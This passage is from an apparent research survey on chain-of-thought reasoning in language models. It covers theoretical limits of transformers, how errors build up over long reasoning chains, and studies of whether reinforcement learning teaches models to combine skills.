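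The estimate is rough because some of the human times are themselves estimates by Claude Opus 4.7, and some questions test memory more than reasoning. The method has since become harder to apply because GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of 37 benchmarks, which left too few difficult questions to determine a time. Estimates that try to correct for this range from about 8 minutes to an hour.

Astra's ability without written steps is also uneven. It solved 97% of school mathematics problems modelled on GSM8K, a benchmark on which direct prompting mostly failed in 2022. It followed chains of up to ten lookups without a mistake, but solved only 31% of sudoku puzzles. Filler helped here too. Counting to 500 before answering raised its score on competition mathematics from 77% to about 90%.

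The task in which Qwen3-4B relied heavily on its written steps also consisted of lookups. If Astra can do ten lookups without writing anything, it may not need to write out six. Whether the steps matter therefore depends on the model as well as the task, and a finding about one model may not hold for its successors.

### Combining two operations internally

A model that answers without written steps may still go through the steps internally. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) examines this with tasks that combine two operations. In one, the model must find the opposite of an English word and translate it into Spanish, so "bogus" leads to "authentic" and then to "auténtico". In another, it must give the birth year of a film's director. The exemplars show only the input and the final answer.

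Models often failed at a combined task even when they could do both of its parts. In these cases, Llama 3 failed 72% of the time with 1 billion parameters and 39% of the time with 405 billion. Written reasoning helped but did not eliminate the failures. GPT-4o failed 49% of the time, and the reasoning model o4-mini failed 18% of the time.

Khandelwal and Pavlick examined how a Llama 3 model with 3 billion weights reached correct answers by decoding its internal state into likely words after each layer. In the translation task, the English opposite appeared partway through the network, before the Spanish word. In the film task, the year appeared without any sign of the director. The two routes had similar accuracy. The direct route, with no detectable intermediate answer, was more common on tasks where roughly the same shift in the network's representations led from every input to its answer.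 The director's name may have been present but undetected, although a second decoding method and interventions on the network gave similar results.

*Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (Meng, Mohammed and Monz, 2026) reports a related mismatch in questions that require combining two documents. When the questions were in Chinese and the documents in various languages, 33% of Gemma 3 27B's correct answers were to questions whose first part it could not answer on its own, compared with 7% when everything was in English. The model still drew on the document containing the answer to the first part, so it seems to have used information that it could not state when asked. It also sometimes answered both parts correctly but got the full question wrong. Giving it the subquestions in order raised its average score on these failures from about 7 to 40 out of 100.

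A direct route from films to years can work for films that appeared often in training, but it is little use for combinations that training never covered. Yao and colleagues' transformers could not answer two-step questions about held-back facts until they learned to write the linking entity. In such cases a written step can be necessary, because it puts the director's name in the text, where the model can use it to find the year.

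A written step doesn't show how the model reached its result, even if the final answer depends on that step. When a model writes that the last letter of "machine" is "e", it may have applied a rule for spelling any word or remembered how this one ends.

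## Why solving in steps can generalise, and how errors build up

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each token goes through them once. A layer can process many parts of the text in parallel, but it can only build on the results of the layers below it. This limits how many operations can depend on one another before the next token comes out, and the limit doesn't grow with the number of steps a problem needs. Writing a step gets around the limit because the written tokens become part of the input, and the next pass through the layers starts from that result. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, describe this as an increase in the network's "effective depth", which grows in proportion to the length of the written solution.

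### Problems that need steps

Suppose five cups stand in a row and someone reads out a long list of rearrangements, such as "move the last cup to the front", then asks for the final order. Each rearrangement acts on the order that the previous one left. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can't solve this problem for lists of every length if it has to answer at once. If it can write T steps first, it can compute anything that a circuit of T logic gates can. In the paper's experiments on rearrangements, small transformers that wrote steps succeeded with only a few layers, while those that answered directly needed many layers or failed.

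In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much different numbers of steps add to what a transformer can compute. Some of their results depend on standard assumptions in complexity theory.

| Steps written for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | A small class of problems that allow a great deal of parallel work, such as counting |
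| About log n | Little more, if anything |
| In proportion to n | Any task that requires tracking a fixed number of possible states, such as the order of the cups |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

In the proof for the larger classes, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, a simple theoretical model of a computer, by writing one token for each of the machine's steps. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that essentially all known results still place transformers without written steps in the small class in the first row. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) starts from Merrill and Sabharwal's bounds on computing time.

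Extra layers can sometimes replace written steps, so a deeper model may not need to write out steps that a shallower one does. One can combine the first rearrangement of the cups with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, then keep combining the results in pairs. A list of 1,000 rearrangements takes ten rounds. Yehudai, Amsel and Bruna (2025), in *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought*, prove that transformers can solve a family of tree-shaped problems of size n either with n written tokens or with a number of layers that grows as the logarithm of n. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) describes a similar trade-off for tracking states.

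The theorems explain less about the tasks that first drew attention to chain-of-thought prompting. In one such task, whether a coin is still heads up depends only on whether the number of flips is odd. Li and colleagues found that a one-layer transformer can learn to work this out without writing any intermediate steps. PaLM 540B has many more layers, yet with direct prompting it did no better than guessing when three people might flip the coin. It had enough depth for the task, so its failure must have had another cause.

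### A procedure that fits and a procedure learned

Feng and colleagues proved that a transformer with five layers can write out a correct solution to any arithmetic expression up to a chosen length, and that four layers are enough for systems of linear equations. Their arithmetic wraps around like a clock, so only a fixed set of numbers can occur. They chose the network's weights by hand, so the proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. The weights may also depend on the chosen length, so the theorem doesn't show that a single network can handle every length. Merrill and Sabharwal's results do apply to a single network, although its internal numbers need more digits as the text grows.

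A transformer can be capable of representing a procedure for long multiplication without learning it in training. Dziri and colleagues point out that transformers can express all the tasks they studied, including long multiplication, yet their GPT-3 models failed on larger problems.

Feng and colleagues had more success in their own experiments. They trained three-layer transformers on written solutions to arithmetic, equations and two other tasks, and accuracy was nearly perfect, even when solving five equations took about 500 tokens. Models trained only on answers mostly scored below 60%. A transformer trained with steps on expressions of up to 15 operators still did well on expressions with 16 to 18. They conclude that it had learned the solution "to some extent", which is fair, but *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024) rightly notes that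 these expressions had at most three more operators than those in training. Feng and colleagues also say that their theory doesn't cover generalisation.

### Joining facts that never appeared together

A model's ability to learn to answer a question directly depends partly on whether the things the question connects appear together in its training text. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, argue that intermediate steps help when those things rarely appear together. Their example is "What is the climate of France's capital?" An encyclopedia's page on France names Paris, and the page on Paris describes its climate, but the page on France usually doesn't. If a model first writes "the capital of France is Paris", it then needs only the climate of Paris, and each step connects things that do appear together in the training text.

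In terms of probability, suppose that A tells us about C only through B. Then

P(C | A) = Σ_B P(C | B) × P(B | A)

where the sum runs over the possible values of B. A model can learn both factors on the right from texts that mention A with B or B with C, even if no text mentions A with C.

They tested this in artificial worlds of 100 yes-or-no variables, some of which influence others. Each training text gave the values of only a few variables that were close together in the network of influences, and 25 pairs of variables never appeared in the same text. A transformer then had to estimate one member of such a pair from the other. Its estimates were much better when it first wrote out the values of other variables. It did about as well when it chose these variables itself as when the researchers chose the ideal ones for it. Writing out irrelevant variables didn't help.

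The control experiments make the explanation convincing. When the training texts gave nearly all the variables at once, writing out steps did not help substantially. When the texts grouped variables that had little influence on one another, the model had no reliable links to chain together. For pairs of variables that had appeared together in training, direct estimates were already almost perfect. Yao and colleagues later found a similar pattern in two-step questions about held-back facts, which their models could answer only by writing the linking entity.

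Prystawski and colleagues also prove that, for variables in a chain, going through the intermediate ones gives a less biased estimate than guessing directly. The proof includes a term that pulls the model towards treating all values as equally likely, so the model has to guess at random about any two variables it has not seen together. This makes the proof less informative than the experiments, where the transformers instead fell back on how common each value was overall. The theory does not explain that behaviour.

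The model in these experiments generalised to pairs that were new by design. Nobody gave it a plan, but it did not have to search hard for one. It kept writing variables, guided by which ones tended to appear together in training, until it reached the target. This works in a web of 100 variables but would be a poor way to find a proof. Prystawski and colleagues also say their results apply more to prompts that simply ask for steps than to prompts with worked examples.

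### Familiar steps in unfamiliar chains

Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, analyse a model that has practised every kind of step but has never seen the whole chain. Their main theorem limits the error on the whole chain by adding up the errors on its steps:

R ≤ (Bk / log 2) × (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T)

- T is the number of steps, including the final answer, and k is the number of tokens the model writes at each step.
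- R_i is the average loss on step i when everything before it is correct. The loss is higher when the model gives the right tokens a lower probability.
- R is the average loss on the final answer when the model works through the chain from its own output.
- B is the largest possible loss on one token.

The proof uses the first mistake in a chain that goes wrong. Everything before that mistake is correct, so R_i already includes it. The model always writes the token to which it assigns the highest probability, so it can write a wrong token only if the right one has a probability of one half or less. The loss on that token is then at least log 2, which adds at least (log 2)/k to the average loss for the step. A low average loss therefore means few mistakes at each step, and adding these up over the steps limits how often a chain contains any mistake.

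Liang and colleagues' theorem assumes that the loss has a maximum and that the text the model reads before each step contains everything it needs for that step. It also assumes that the training examples of each step resemble the correct states in the new chain. If they don't, the bound gains a further term for each step. Zhao and colleagues' theorem compares whole problems, so it gives no useful bound for an unseen combination. Measuring novelty step by step is more useful because every step can be familiar even when the chain is entirely new.

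The factor in front of the sum does not depend on T, but the sum has T terms. If every step has the same loss, doubling T doubles the sum, and the sum grows faster if later steps are harder. Liang and colleagues construct a task in which every mistake reaches the final answer, so a better proof could not remove this growth in general. The part of the bound that covers the extra error from limited data grows more slowly, with the square root of T for a given number of training examples per step, because a single predictor learns from the examples of all the steps.

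The experiment used strings of six symbols and five operations: reverse, substitute, duplicate, remove duplicates and rotate. Qwen3-4B was fine-tuned on chains of these operations. The chains varied in length, but each training set had about the same total number of steps. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on new chains.

| Training data | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
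| Single steps, written out | 91.8 | 63.1 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| Three-step chains, written out | 99.3 | 95.7 | 88.9 | 79.3 |
| Three- and five-step chains, written out | 100.0 | 97.9 | 94.0 | 90.4 |
| Three-step chains, answers only | 75.9 | 30.2 | 11.0 | 5.1 |

The model trained only on single steps solved chains it had never seen, but mostly short ones. If its chance of a mistake had been the same at every step, its 91.8% accuracy on three-step chains would have fallen to about 77% on nine-step chains, but it scored 22.3%. The training states probably did not resemble the test states closely enough. In this format, the model carries a list of the operations still to do, and a model trained on one operation at a time has not been trained to take the first item off a list of nine. Short chains provide that training, and they made far more difference than the theorem alone would suggest.

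In another test, Liang and colleagues included one operation in single-step training examples but not in any longer chains. This resembles SCAN's "jump" split, on which Lake and Baroni's best network scored 1.2%. With written steps, Qwen3-4B solved between 66.7% and 87.1% of nine-step chains, depending on which operation was held out. But Qwen3-4B's pretraining text must have contained words like "reverse" in many combinations, while Lake and Baroni's recurrent networks had no similar exposure to "jump".

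Liang and colleagues then removed the record of the current state (the remaining operations and the current input) from the written steps. Average accuracy fell from 96.9% to 95.6% on three-step chains, and from 85.4% to 67.6% on seven-step chains. They take this as support for the assumption that the state must be complete. But the question still lists all the operations, so the model could in principle look back and work out where it was. The result more directly suggests that keeping track of the current position is a source of error, and that writing it down makes the next step easier.

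### Why long chains fail

Dziri and colleagues argued in 2023 that long chains are bound to fail. In the simplest version of their argument, a problem needs n operations, and the model gets each one wrong with probability ε, independently of the others. If any mistake spoils the answer, the chance of success is (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a 1% error rate, the chance of success is 90% after ten operations and 37% after a hundred.

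When each operation acts on the result of the last, they also allow for recovery. Let s_n be the chance that the result is right after n steps, and let c be the largest chance that a wrong result becomes right again at the next step. Then

s_n ≤ (1 − ε − c) × s_{n−1} + c

and as the chain gets longer, this limit on success approaches c / (c + ε). Coin flips are a good illustration. A model that has lost track of the coin gets back on track if it makes the same kind of mistake again, so c equals ε and the chance of success settles at one half. For tasks like multiplication, Dziri and colleagues assume that c is much smaller than ε, because a wrong number rarely leads back to the right one. Accuracy then falls almost to zero.

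They present this as a possible inherent limit of transformers, but acknowledge that the argument applies to any system that estimates the operations, which would include a pupil working by hand. The argument also sets no minimum for ε. A model that made an average of one mistake per million steps would still complete about 90% of 100,000-step chains without a mistake.

Dziri and colleagues also sorted the errors in models' written working into local errors, where the model gets an operation wrong although its inputs are right, and propagated errors, where the operation is right but an input is already wrong. Propagated errors were usually more common, and they infer that models can do single steps but fail to plan and combine them. However, a model that followed the procedure perfectly apart from rare slips would produce the same pattern, because a single early slip makes every value that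 depends on it wrong.

### Testing constant errors on last letters

The last-letter scores show whether the error rate really stays constant. If Zhou and colleagues' model had made independent errors at the same rate for every word, its chain-of-thought score of 84.2% on four-word lists would have become about 60% on twelve-word lists, since 0.842³ is 0.597. The actual score was 31.8%. With least-to-most prompting, 94.0% would have become about 83%, and the actual score was 74.0%. One can also work backwards from each score to the error rate per word that would produce it:

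| Implied error per word (%) | 4 words | 6 words | 8 words | 10 words | 12 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 4.2 | 6.0 | 8.3 | 8.8 | 9.1 |
| Least-to-most | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.5 |

The error rate more than doubles for chain-of-thought prompting, so errors accumulating at a constant rate can't explain the fall in score. Differences in difficulty between lists can't explain it either. The model would solve twelve-word lists that are easy throughout more often than the average error rate implies, which would make the actual score higher than predicted, not lower.

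The rise is less certain for least-to-most prompting. A four-word list takes three joins and a twelve-word list takes eleven. Counting joins instead of words lowers the prediction for twelve words to about 80%, and with 500 lists of each length, the remaining gap of six points could be chance. The prompt with four exemplars gives clearer evidence. It scored 96.0% on four-word lists, which by the same count predicts about 86% on twelve-word lists, but it scored 76.6%.

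Each step seems to get harder as words are added because the strings get longer. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model has to join more letters in a single step at the end, and in least-to-most prompting, it has to copy a longer string each time it adds a letter. Longer strings also contain more repeated letters, which may make it easier to lose track of the position in the string. In one chain-of-thought failure, the model turned "teysys" into "teyssy".

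Stechly and colleagues missed the same difficulty because their 118 single-step sums tested the arithmetic but not the copying of a long expression. A model can have learned a procedure that works at any length and still carry it out less reliably because the text it has to handle keeps growing. Liang and colleagues' bound allows a different error for each step, so it fits steps that get harder better than the constant error rate that Dziri and colleagues assumed.

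### When a small mistake grows

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, treat a chain of thought as a series of questions and answers. For 7 × 26, the questions are 7 × 2, then 10 × 14, then 7 × 6, then 140 + 42. The benefit of the method is that a model that has only learned one-digit multiplication, multiplication by 10 and addition can answer all four, even if its training never included a problem like 7 × 26.

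The drawback is that the model's own answers determine the later questions. If it answers 15 instead of 14 to the first question, the second becomes 10 × 15 and the final answer is 192 instead of 182, so an error of 1 has grown to 10. Zhang, Dong and colleagues therefore split the error into the error the model would make on the last question if everything before it had been correct, and the error that comes from reaching the wrong last question.

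How the second part grows depends on two numbers. One, φ, limits how much a difference between two questions can grow in the model's answers. The other, δ, limits how much differences in earlier questions and answers can grow in the next question. In the main case, the error after K steps is limited by a multiple of

1 + φδ + (φδ)² + … + (φδ)^(K−2)

With ten steps, this sum is about 2 if φδ is one half, 9 if φδ is 1, and 511 if φδ is 2. As the number of steps increases, the errors in these three cases respectively stay bounded, grow in proportion to the number of steps, and grow exponentially. Errors can also grow exponentially when φδ is small, if φ is below 1 and δ is above 1. Zhang, Dong and colleagues also show that without a limit on such growth, a model that is almost perfect on every question can still end up with the largest possible error.

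The analysis suits calculations where a nearly right answer has some value. It is less useful for last letters or SCAN, where one wrong symbol makes the whole answer wrong. It also describes the worst case, and Zhang, Dong and colleagues don't measure φ or δ for any language model, so we can't tell from it which kind of growth to expect in practice.

### Choosing the steps and repairing mistakes

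These theories mostly take the choice of steps as given. Feng and colleagues fixed the solution format, Liang and colleagues trained on correct steps, and Zhang, Dong and colleagues assume that the rule for producing the next question is available. Only Prystawski and colleagues let the model choose its own steps, in a world where almost any nearby variable was a reasonable choice. A model could therefore have a tiny error rate in carrying out each step and still fail because it chose the wrong steps, as often happened on GSM8K.

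The theories also largely leave out checking. In Liang and colleagues' bound, any mistake may ruin the chain, and Dziri and colleagues consider only the chance that a wrong result becomes right by accident. But when von Recum and colleagues inserted wrong steps into the reasoning of reasoning models, the models noticed and corrected them. Suppose a model makes a mistake in 1% of steps but also has a 9% chance at each step of noticing and repairing an earlier one. By Dziri and colleagues' own formula, its accuracy would level off at 90% however long the chain became. Without repairs, it would fall to 37% after a hundred steps and continue towards zero.

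That calculation is optimistic because it assumes the model repairs old mistakes as easily as recent ones and that neither rate changes as the text grows. The last-letter scores suggest that the error rate, at least, does change. A model may also replace a correct step with a wrong one, which adds to ε. Dziri and colleagues recommended combining transformers with planning modules and methods for refining their answers, so they did not regard the collapse as inevitable for a system that can plan and revise.

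## Whether reinforcement learning teaches models to combine skills

A prompt can show a model two operations separately and then ask for both at once. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 open-weight models on tasks of this kind, using symbols with invented meanings. An asterisk before two words replaces each with its opposite, so "* Dry Lie" gives "Wet Stand". A hash sign after two words swaps them, so "Sad Less #" gives "Less Sad". The answer to "* Rich Humble #" is therefore "Proud Poor". The models already knew the opposites, but they could learn what the symbols meant only from the exemplars. Some exemplars showed one operation and others showed both, in random order.

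Adding examples of the combined task to the prompt raised accuracy, but adding examples of the single operations lowered it for most models. Llama 13B's accuracy fell by 7.5 points on average when the prompt had 30 examples of each operation instead of 2.

In their wrong answers, the models often carried out just one of the two operations, and the more exemplars of an operation the prompt contained, the more often they did only that one. They seem to have looked for exemplars with similar symbols and applied the same operation. When Liu and colleagues replaced the symbols in the combined exemplars and the query with brackets, adding single-operation exemplars made little difference.

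Writing out the steps in the combined exemplars did not reliably help. Given "* Grow Respect #", a model correctly wrote "Shrink Disrespect #" and then only had to swap the words, but it applied both operations again and wrote "Respect Grow". Liu and colleagues therefore tried labelling every exemplar with its place in the sequence, so that "* Dry Lie" became step 1, "Wet Stand" step 2, and a row of question marks step 3. The table shows the accuracy of half of the models with 30 exemplars of each operation and two of the combined task.

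| Model | No steps | Steps | Labelled steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 13B | 56.2 | 51.2 | 58.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 80.8 | 77.6 | 87.2 |
| Mistral 8x7B | 71.2 | 77.6 | 87.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.2 | 92.2 | 91.3 |
| DeepSeek-distilled 8B | 58.2 | 60.7 | 75.1 |
| DeepSeek-distilled 70B | 71.3 | 85.9 | 88.7 |

Unlabelled steps lowered the scores of five of the 12 models. Every model except Llama 3.3 70B scored higher with labelled steps than with unlabelled ones. But a label gives the model part of the plan by showing where an operation belongs, much as Zhou and colleagues' splitting exemplars did on SCAN. None of these models is close to the strongest available now, so the results are better evidence of which failures can occur than of how often they still do.

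### From the prompt into training

The two distilled models in the table learned from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024. Before then, users who wanted a model to reason in steps usually had to ask it to do so or show it examples. Developers now train models to write long chains of steps for any problem that seems to need them.

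The instruction "let's think step by step" adds little for a reasoning model, which writes out the steps without being told to. It helped GPT-4 Turbo on the last-letters task because that model otherwise tended to answer straight away.

Worked exemplars can still matter because they can contain information as well as a format. Exemplars with steps raised the larger distilled model's score by 14.6 points, about as much as they raised the score of Llama 3.3 70B, which is not a reasoning model. On disguised Blocksworld, by contrast, a solved example made o1-preview less accurate. One difference is that the Blocksworld prompt already stated all the rules, while models could learn the meanings of the asterisk and the hash sign only from the exemplars.

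### Learning from checked answers

The usual training method is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several solutions to the same problem, and each gets a score of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In group relative policy optimisation, which the studies below use in one version or another, training compares each solution with the rest of its group:

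A = (v − m) / s

Here v is the solution's score, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. If two of eight solutions are right, A is about 1.7 for those two and about −0.6 for the other six. Training then makes solutions with a positive A more probable and the others less probable. Nobody shows the model a correct solution or marks its individual steps.

If all eight solutions are right or all eight are wrong, A is zero for each and the model learns nothing from the problem. In *Composition-RL*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) measured how much training data this wastes. They trained a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model on 12,000 mathematics problems, and within 50 training steps it solved more than half of them on every attempt. That share later settled at about 75%, which left roughly 3,000 useful problems.

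Problems that are too hard are just as useless. A model with a 20% chance of solving a problem will get at least one of eight attempts right 83% of the time. With a 1% chance, it will do so only 8% of the time. Reinforcement learning of this kind can only strengthen solutions that the model sometimes finds.

Some researchers conclude that reinforcement learning adds no new abilities and only helps a model reach solutions it could already find in fewer attempts. Their main evidence is that the original model tends to catch up with the trained one when both get many attempts at each problem. Combining known skills is a good test of this view, because researchers can check that a model has each skill and then ask for a combination it can't yet do.

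### Nested functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, ran such a test on Llama 3.1 8B with 25 functions that change a string of letters. One deletes adjacent duplicate letters, turning "tiheass" into "tiheas". The functions had names like "func_16" that don't indicate what they do. The model first learned each function separately by imitating correct solutions, with the function's definition removed from the prompt. Reinforcement learning then used problems that gave only the functions' names.

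When the second stage used problems that combined two functions, as in func_2(func_16(x)), accuracy on three nested functions rose from 5% to about 30%, and on four from 1% to 15%. A model that practised only single functions in the second stage got about 90% of those right but stayed near zero on three nested functions. The test problems used functions that had never appeared in a combination during reinforcement learning, so the test resembles SCAN's "jump" split as well as its length split.

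The model's mistakes also changed after it was trained on pairs. Before, more than half of its answers to three-function problems ignored the nesting, and more than a third misread it. Afterwards, none ignored the nesting, and most failures came from getting a single function wrong.

Training on string functions helped somewhat with a different task, Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown solved about 17% of three-number puzzles. After reinforcement learning on nested string functions, it solved 35%, compared with about 20% after practice on single functions. A model that had not learned the basics of Countdown did not improve.

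Yuan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning teaches new skills, and their results over many attempts support this. On problems with five functions, the trained model's lead over the untrained one grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with roughly a thousand. If training had only made the model produce solutions it already knew more often, the lead should have shrunk with more attempts.

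However, before reinforcement learning, the Llama model had been trained to imitate about 116,000 solutions that each involved a single function, which may have taught it to stop after one. Llama's pretraining text must include a lot of code with nested calls, so reinforcement learning may have partly restored a tendency that the imitation training had suppressed. Giving the original Llama the definitions and asking it to apply three nested functions would help to settle this.

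They also tried training the model to imitate its own correct solutions to the two-function problems. It reached only 15% on new pairs and never more than 2.6% on three functions. Imitation can still teach a model to combine skills, since Liang and colleagues' Qwen3-4B learned to do so from written three-step chains, which came from a program that recorded the state after each step. A model that mostly misreads nesting has fewer good solutions of its own to imitate, and imitating them does nothing to discourage the bad ones.

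### Skills that stayed separate

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in mathematics. In *OMEGA*, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning on two kinds of problem at a time, then tested it on problems that need both. Accuracy on the single skills often rose a lot, for example by nearly 70 points from 13% on questions about rotating polygons. On the combined problems, most gains were 6 points or less.

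Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the lack of combined problems in training, which matches their own failure when they trained on single functions. But OMEGA's combinations are also of a different kind, because Sun, Hu and colleagues deliberately excluded problems that can be solved by applying one skill and then the other. One pairing trains the model on finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and on finding the real roots of a polynomial, then tests it on finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, such as x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4.

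The answer is x² + 1, which has no real roots. A model that found every real root of both polynomials would get 1 for the first and 2 and −2 for the second, with no root in common. To succeed, it has to compare factors instead of roots. Reinforcement learning did not improve performance on this pairing. This shows a limit in extending two ideas to a new kind of object, which is different from failing to use one answer in the next step.

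The two best pairings gained 7.5 and 15 points. When Sun, Hu and colleagues replaced one of the trained skills with a neighbouring one, the gain shrank considerably, and replacing both often removed it. So the models could combine skills to some extent without combined training, when the skills were close to what the test required.

*Select and Improve* appears to contradict Yuan and colleagues more directly. In that study, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on arithmetic with 11 relabelled numbers. Some problems give a starting number and a list of operations, and ask for the result. Others give the result and ask for the starting number. They first trained the model to imitate solutions to these problems, then used reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems, where each answer feeds into the next problem. Reinforcement learning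 improved the model substantially if the solutions it had imitated included chains of two problems, but otherwise did not improve it at all, even though the model could solve the individual problems.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues say that their results are "in tension" with Yuan and colleagues', but different starting points may explain both results. Yuan and colleagues began reinforcement learning with pairs, which their model could often solve given enough attempts. The arithmetic model had to begin with chains of at least three parts. If it almost never solved one, nearly all its groups of eight attempts would have been entirely wrong, and it would have learned nothing from them. Starting reinforcement learning on two-part chains, without any earlier combined examples, would test this.

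Another experiment in *Select and Improve* supports the sceptics better. One can solve the arithmetic problems by working forwards through the operations or backwards by undoing them. The model imitated solutions that used one method or both, all for problems with two to five operations. The table shows its accuracy on problems with six to nine operations.

| Methods in the imitated solutions | Before reinforcement learning | After training on 2–5 operations | After training on 6–9 operations |
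|---|---|---|---|
| Backwards only | 24.5 | 18.4 | 50.8 |
| Forwards only | 57.0 | 48.0 | 58.3 |
| Both | 47.0 | 60.0 | 95.7 |

Reinforcement learning taught the model that could already use both methods which one suited each kind of problem, and training on harder problems also made it carry out the methods more reliably. The model that could use only the forward method never learned to work backwards. It scored about 11% on problems that required finding an unknown starting number, both before and after reinforcement learning on problems of exactly that kind.

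### Practising the parts or the whole

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of practice more systematically. Its tasks involve ways that programs store data, such as lists and search trees. A single task requires one operation. For example, inserting 4 at position 2 of the list 1, 2, 3 gives 1, 2, 4, 3, since positions count from zero. A combined task might also require deleting the item at position 0 and then inserting 5 at position 1, which gives 2, 5, 4, 3.

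Qwen3-4B models trained only on single operations got better at them but gained little on sequences. Training on sequences improved performance on sequences and led to about the same performance on single operations as training on those alone. The contrast was larger when a sequence mixed insertions with deletions, and it also appeared in OLMo 3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

It was largest when the solution branched. To build a segment tree, which stores summaries of parts of a list, the model has to work out several results separately and then combine them. All the models performed the single operations almost perfectly, but for those trained only on single operations, accuracy on whole trees soon fell to nearly zero as the lists got longer. Training on whole trees helped a good deal, though accuracy still fell steeply with length.

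The comparison slightly favours sequence training, because both groups had the same number of training steps and a sequence gives more practice per problem. The extra practice might explain why sequence training also improved single operations, but it can't explain the failure on trees, where models trained on single operations already performed those operations almost perfectly.

He and colleagues offer a theorem that limits the chance of failing a combined task:

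P(failure) ≤ C × ε

Here ε is the error rate on single operations, and C measures how poorly the single-operation training covers the situations that arise in the combined task. For a task with T steps, C is at least T. With 20 steps, an error rate of 1% and training that matches the situations perfectly, the chance of failure is at most 20%. The bound is weaker if the combined task leads to situations that are rare in training. If some of them never occur in training, such as having several branches open at once, there is no bound. Like Liang and colleagues' bound, this one doesn't prove that a model will do badly.

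The reverse direction is simpler. Every sequence begins with a single operation, so if a mistake there makes the final answer wrong, a model that rarely fails on sequences must rarely fail on that operation.

### Joining mathematics problems

Xu and colleagues joined problems that had become too easy so that they could still use them. One problem asks for the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3, which is 7. They call this sum X. In a second problem, they replace the number 1 with Y and add that Y is 6 less than X. The model has to solve the first problem before it can start on the second.

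They trained some Qwen3 models on two-part problems and others on the original problems, then tested both groups on three-part problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model size (weights) | Trained on original problems | Trained on two-part problems |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3 | 69.4 |
| 8 billion | 46.4 | 73.7 |
| 14 billion | 70.1 | 80.4 |
| 30 billion | 58.5 | 78.4 |

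The link between the two problems mattered. The 4-billion-weight model averaged 30.3% on six standard benchmarks after training on linked problems, 28.1% after training on the same number of original problems, and 24.8% after training on pairs placed side by side without a link. Giving the model the value of X removed the advantage of linking. Of the solutions Xu and colleagues examined, only 0.43% reached the right final answer with a wrong value for X, so the models were generally solving both parts.

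Training on ordinary mathematics problems also helped with linked ones. It raised one 1.5-billion-parameter model's score by 2.3 points on ordinary problems and 6.6 points on two-part versions. This is more transfer than He and colleagues found from training on single operations, probably because an ordinary mathematics problem already takes several dependent steps. A skill counted as single in one study can therefore be a combination of skills in another.

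### New structures and longer ones

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, object that Yuan and colleagues, among others, treat extra length as if it were a new combination. A three-part problem is longer than a two-part problem, but its structure is much the same. To separate length from new combinations, they sort Countdown expressions by structure. For example, 4, 3, 2 and 2 can make 16 as 2 × 2 × 3 + 4, while the same four numbers in another puzzle might need the form A / (B − C / D).

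Qwen2.5 models were trained on puzzles with three or four numbers. Given 32 attempts per puzzle, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 68% of five-number puzzles and 41% of six-number puzzles at least once.

For the test of new structures, they removed the pattern A / B + C and all its four-number extensions from the training puzzles. The 1.5-billion-weight model still learned to solve puzzles with these patterns, beginning with the three-number one. It could already write the patterns before training, but had very rarely done so in puzzles that called for them. It therefore learned when to use a structure without having been rewarded for using it. This result is better evidence that a model can find a combination than success on nested functions is, because a Countdown puzzle doesn't state which operations to use, while a nested-function question gives their order.

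Some structures remained harder than others of the same length. The model was right 88% of the time when its answer divided one pair of numbers by another, 77% when it divided an expression with three numbers by a single number, and only 61% when it divided a single number by an expression with three. For a model with 7 billion weights, the figures were 91%, 83% and 80%.

Park and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the need to look ahead. In A / (B − C / D), the model writes "A /" before the bracket, but whether that is the right start depends on what goes in the bracket. A model that reasons before answering could learn to avoid this difficulty by working out the bracket first, and the larger model had partly done so.

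### What the training has to include

Put side by side, the studies conflict less than their conclusions do.

| Study | Practice in reinforcement learning | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | single functions | three nested functions | near zero |
| Yuan and colleagues | two nested functions | three nested functions | about 30% |
| Sun, Hu and colleagues | two skills, separately | problems that merge them | little or no gain |
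| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | chains of 3–5 parts | chains of 3–5 parts | gain only after imitating two-part chains |
| He and colleagues | single operations | sequences and trees | little gain |
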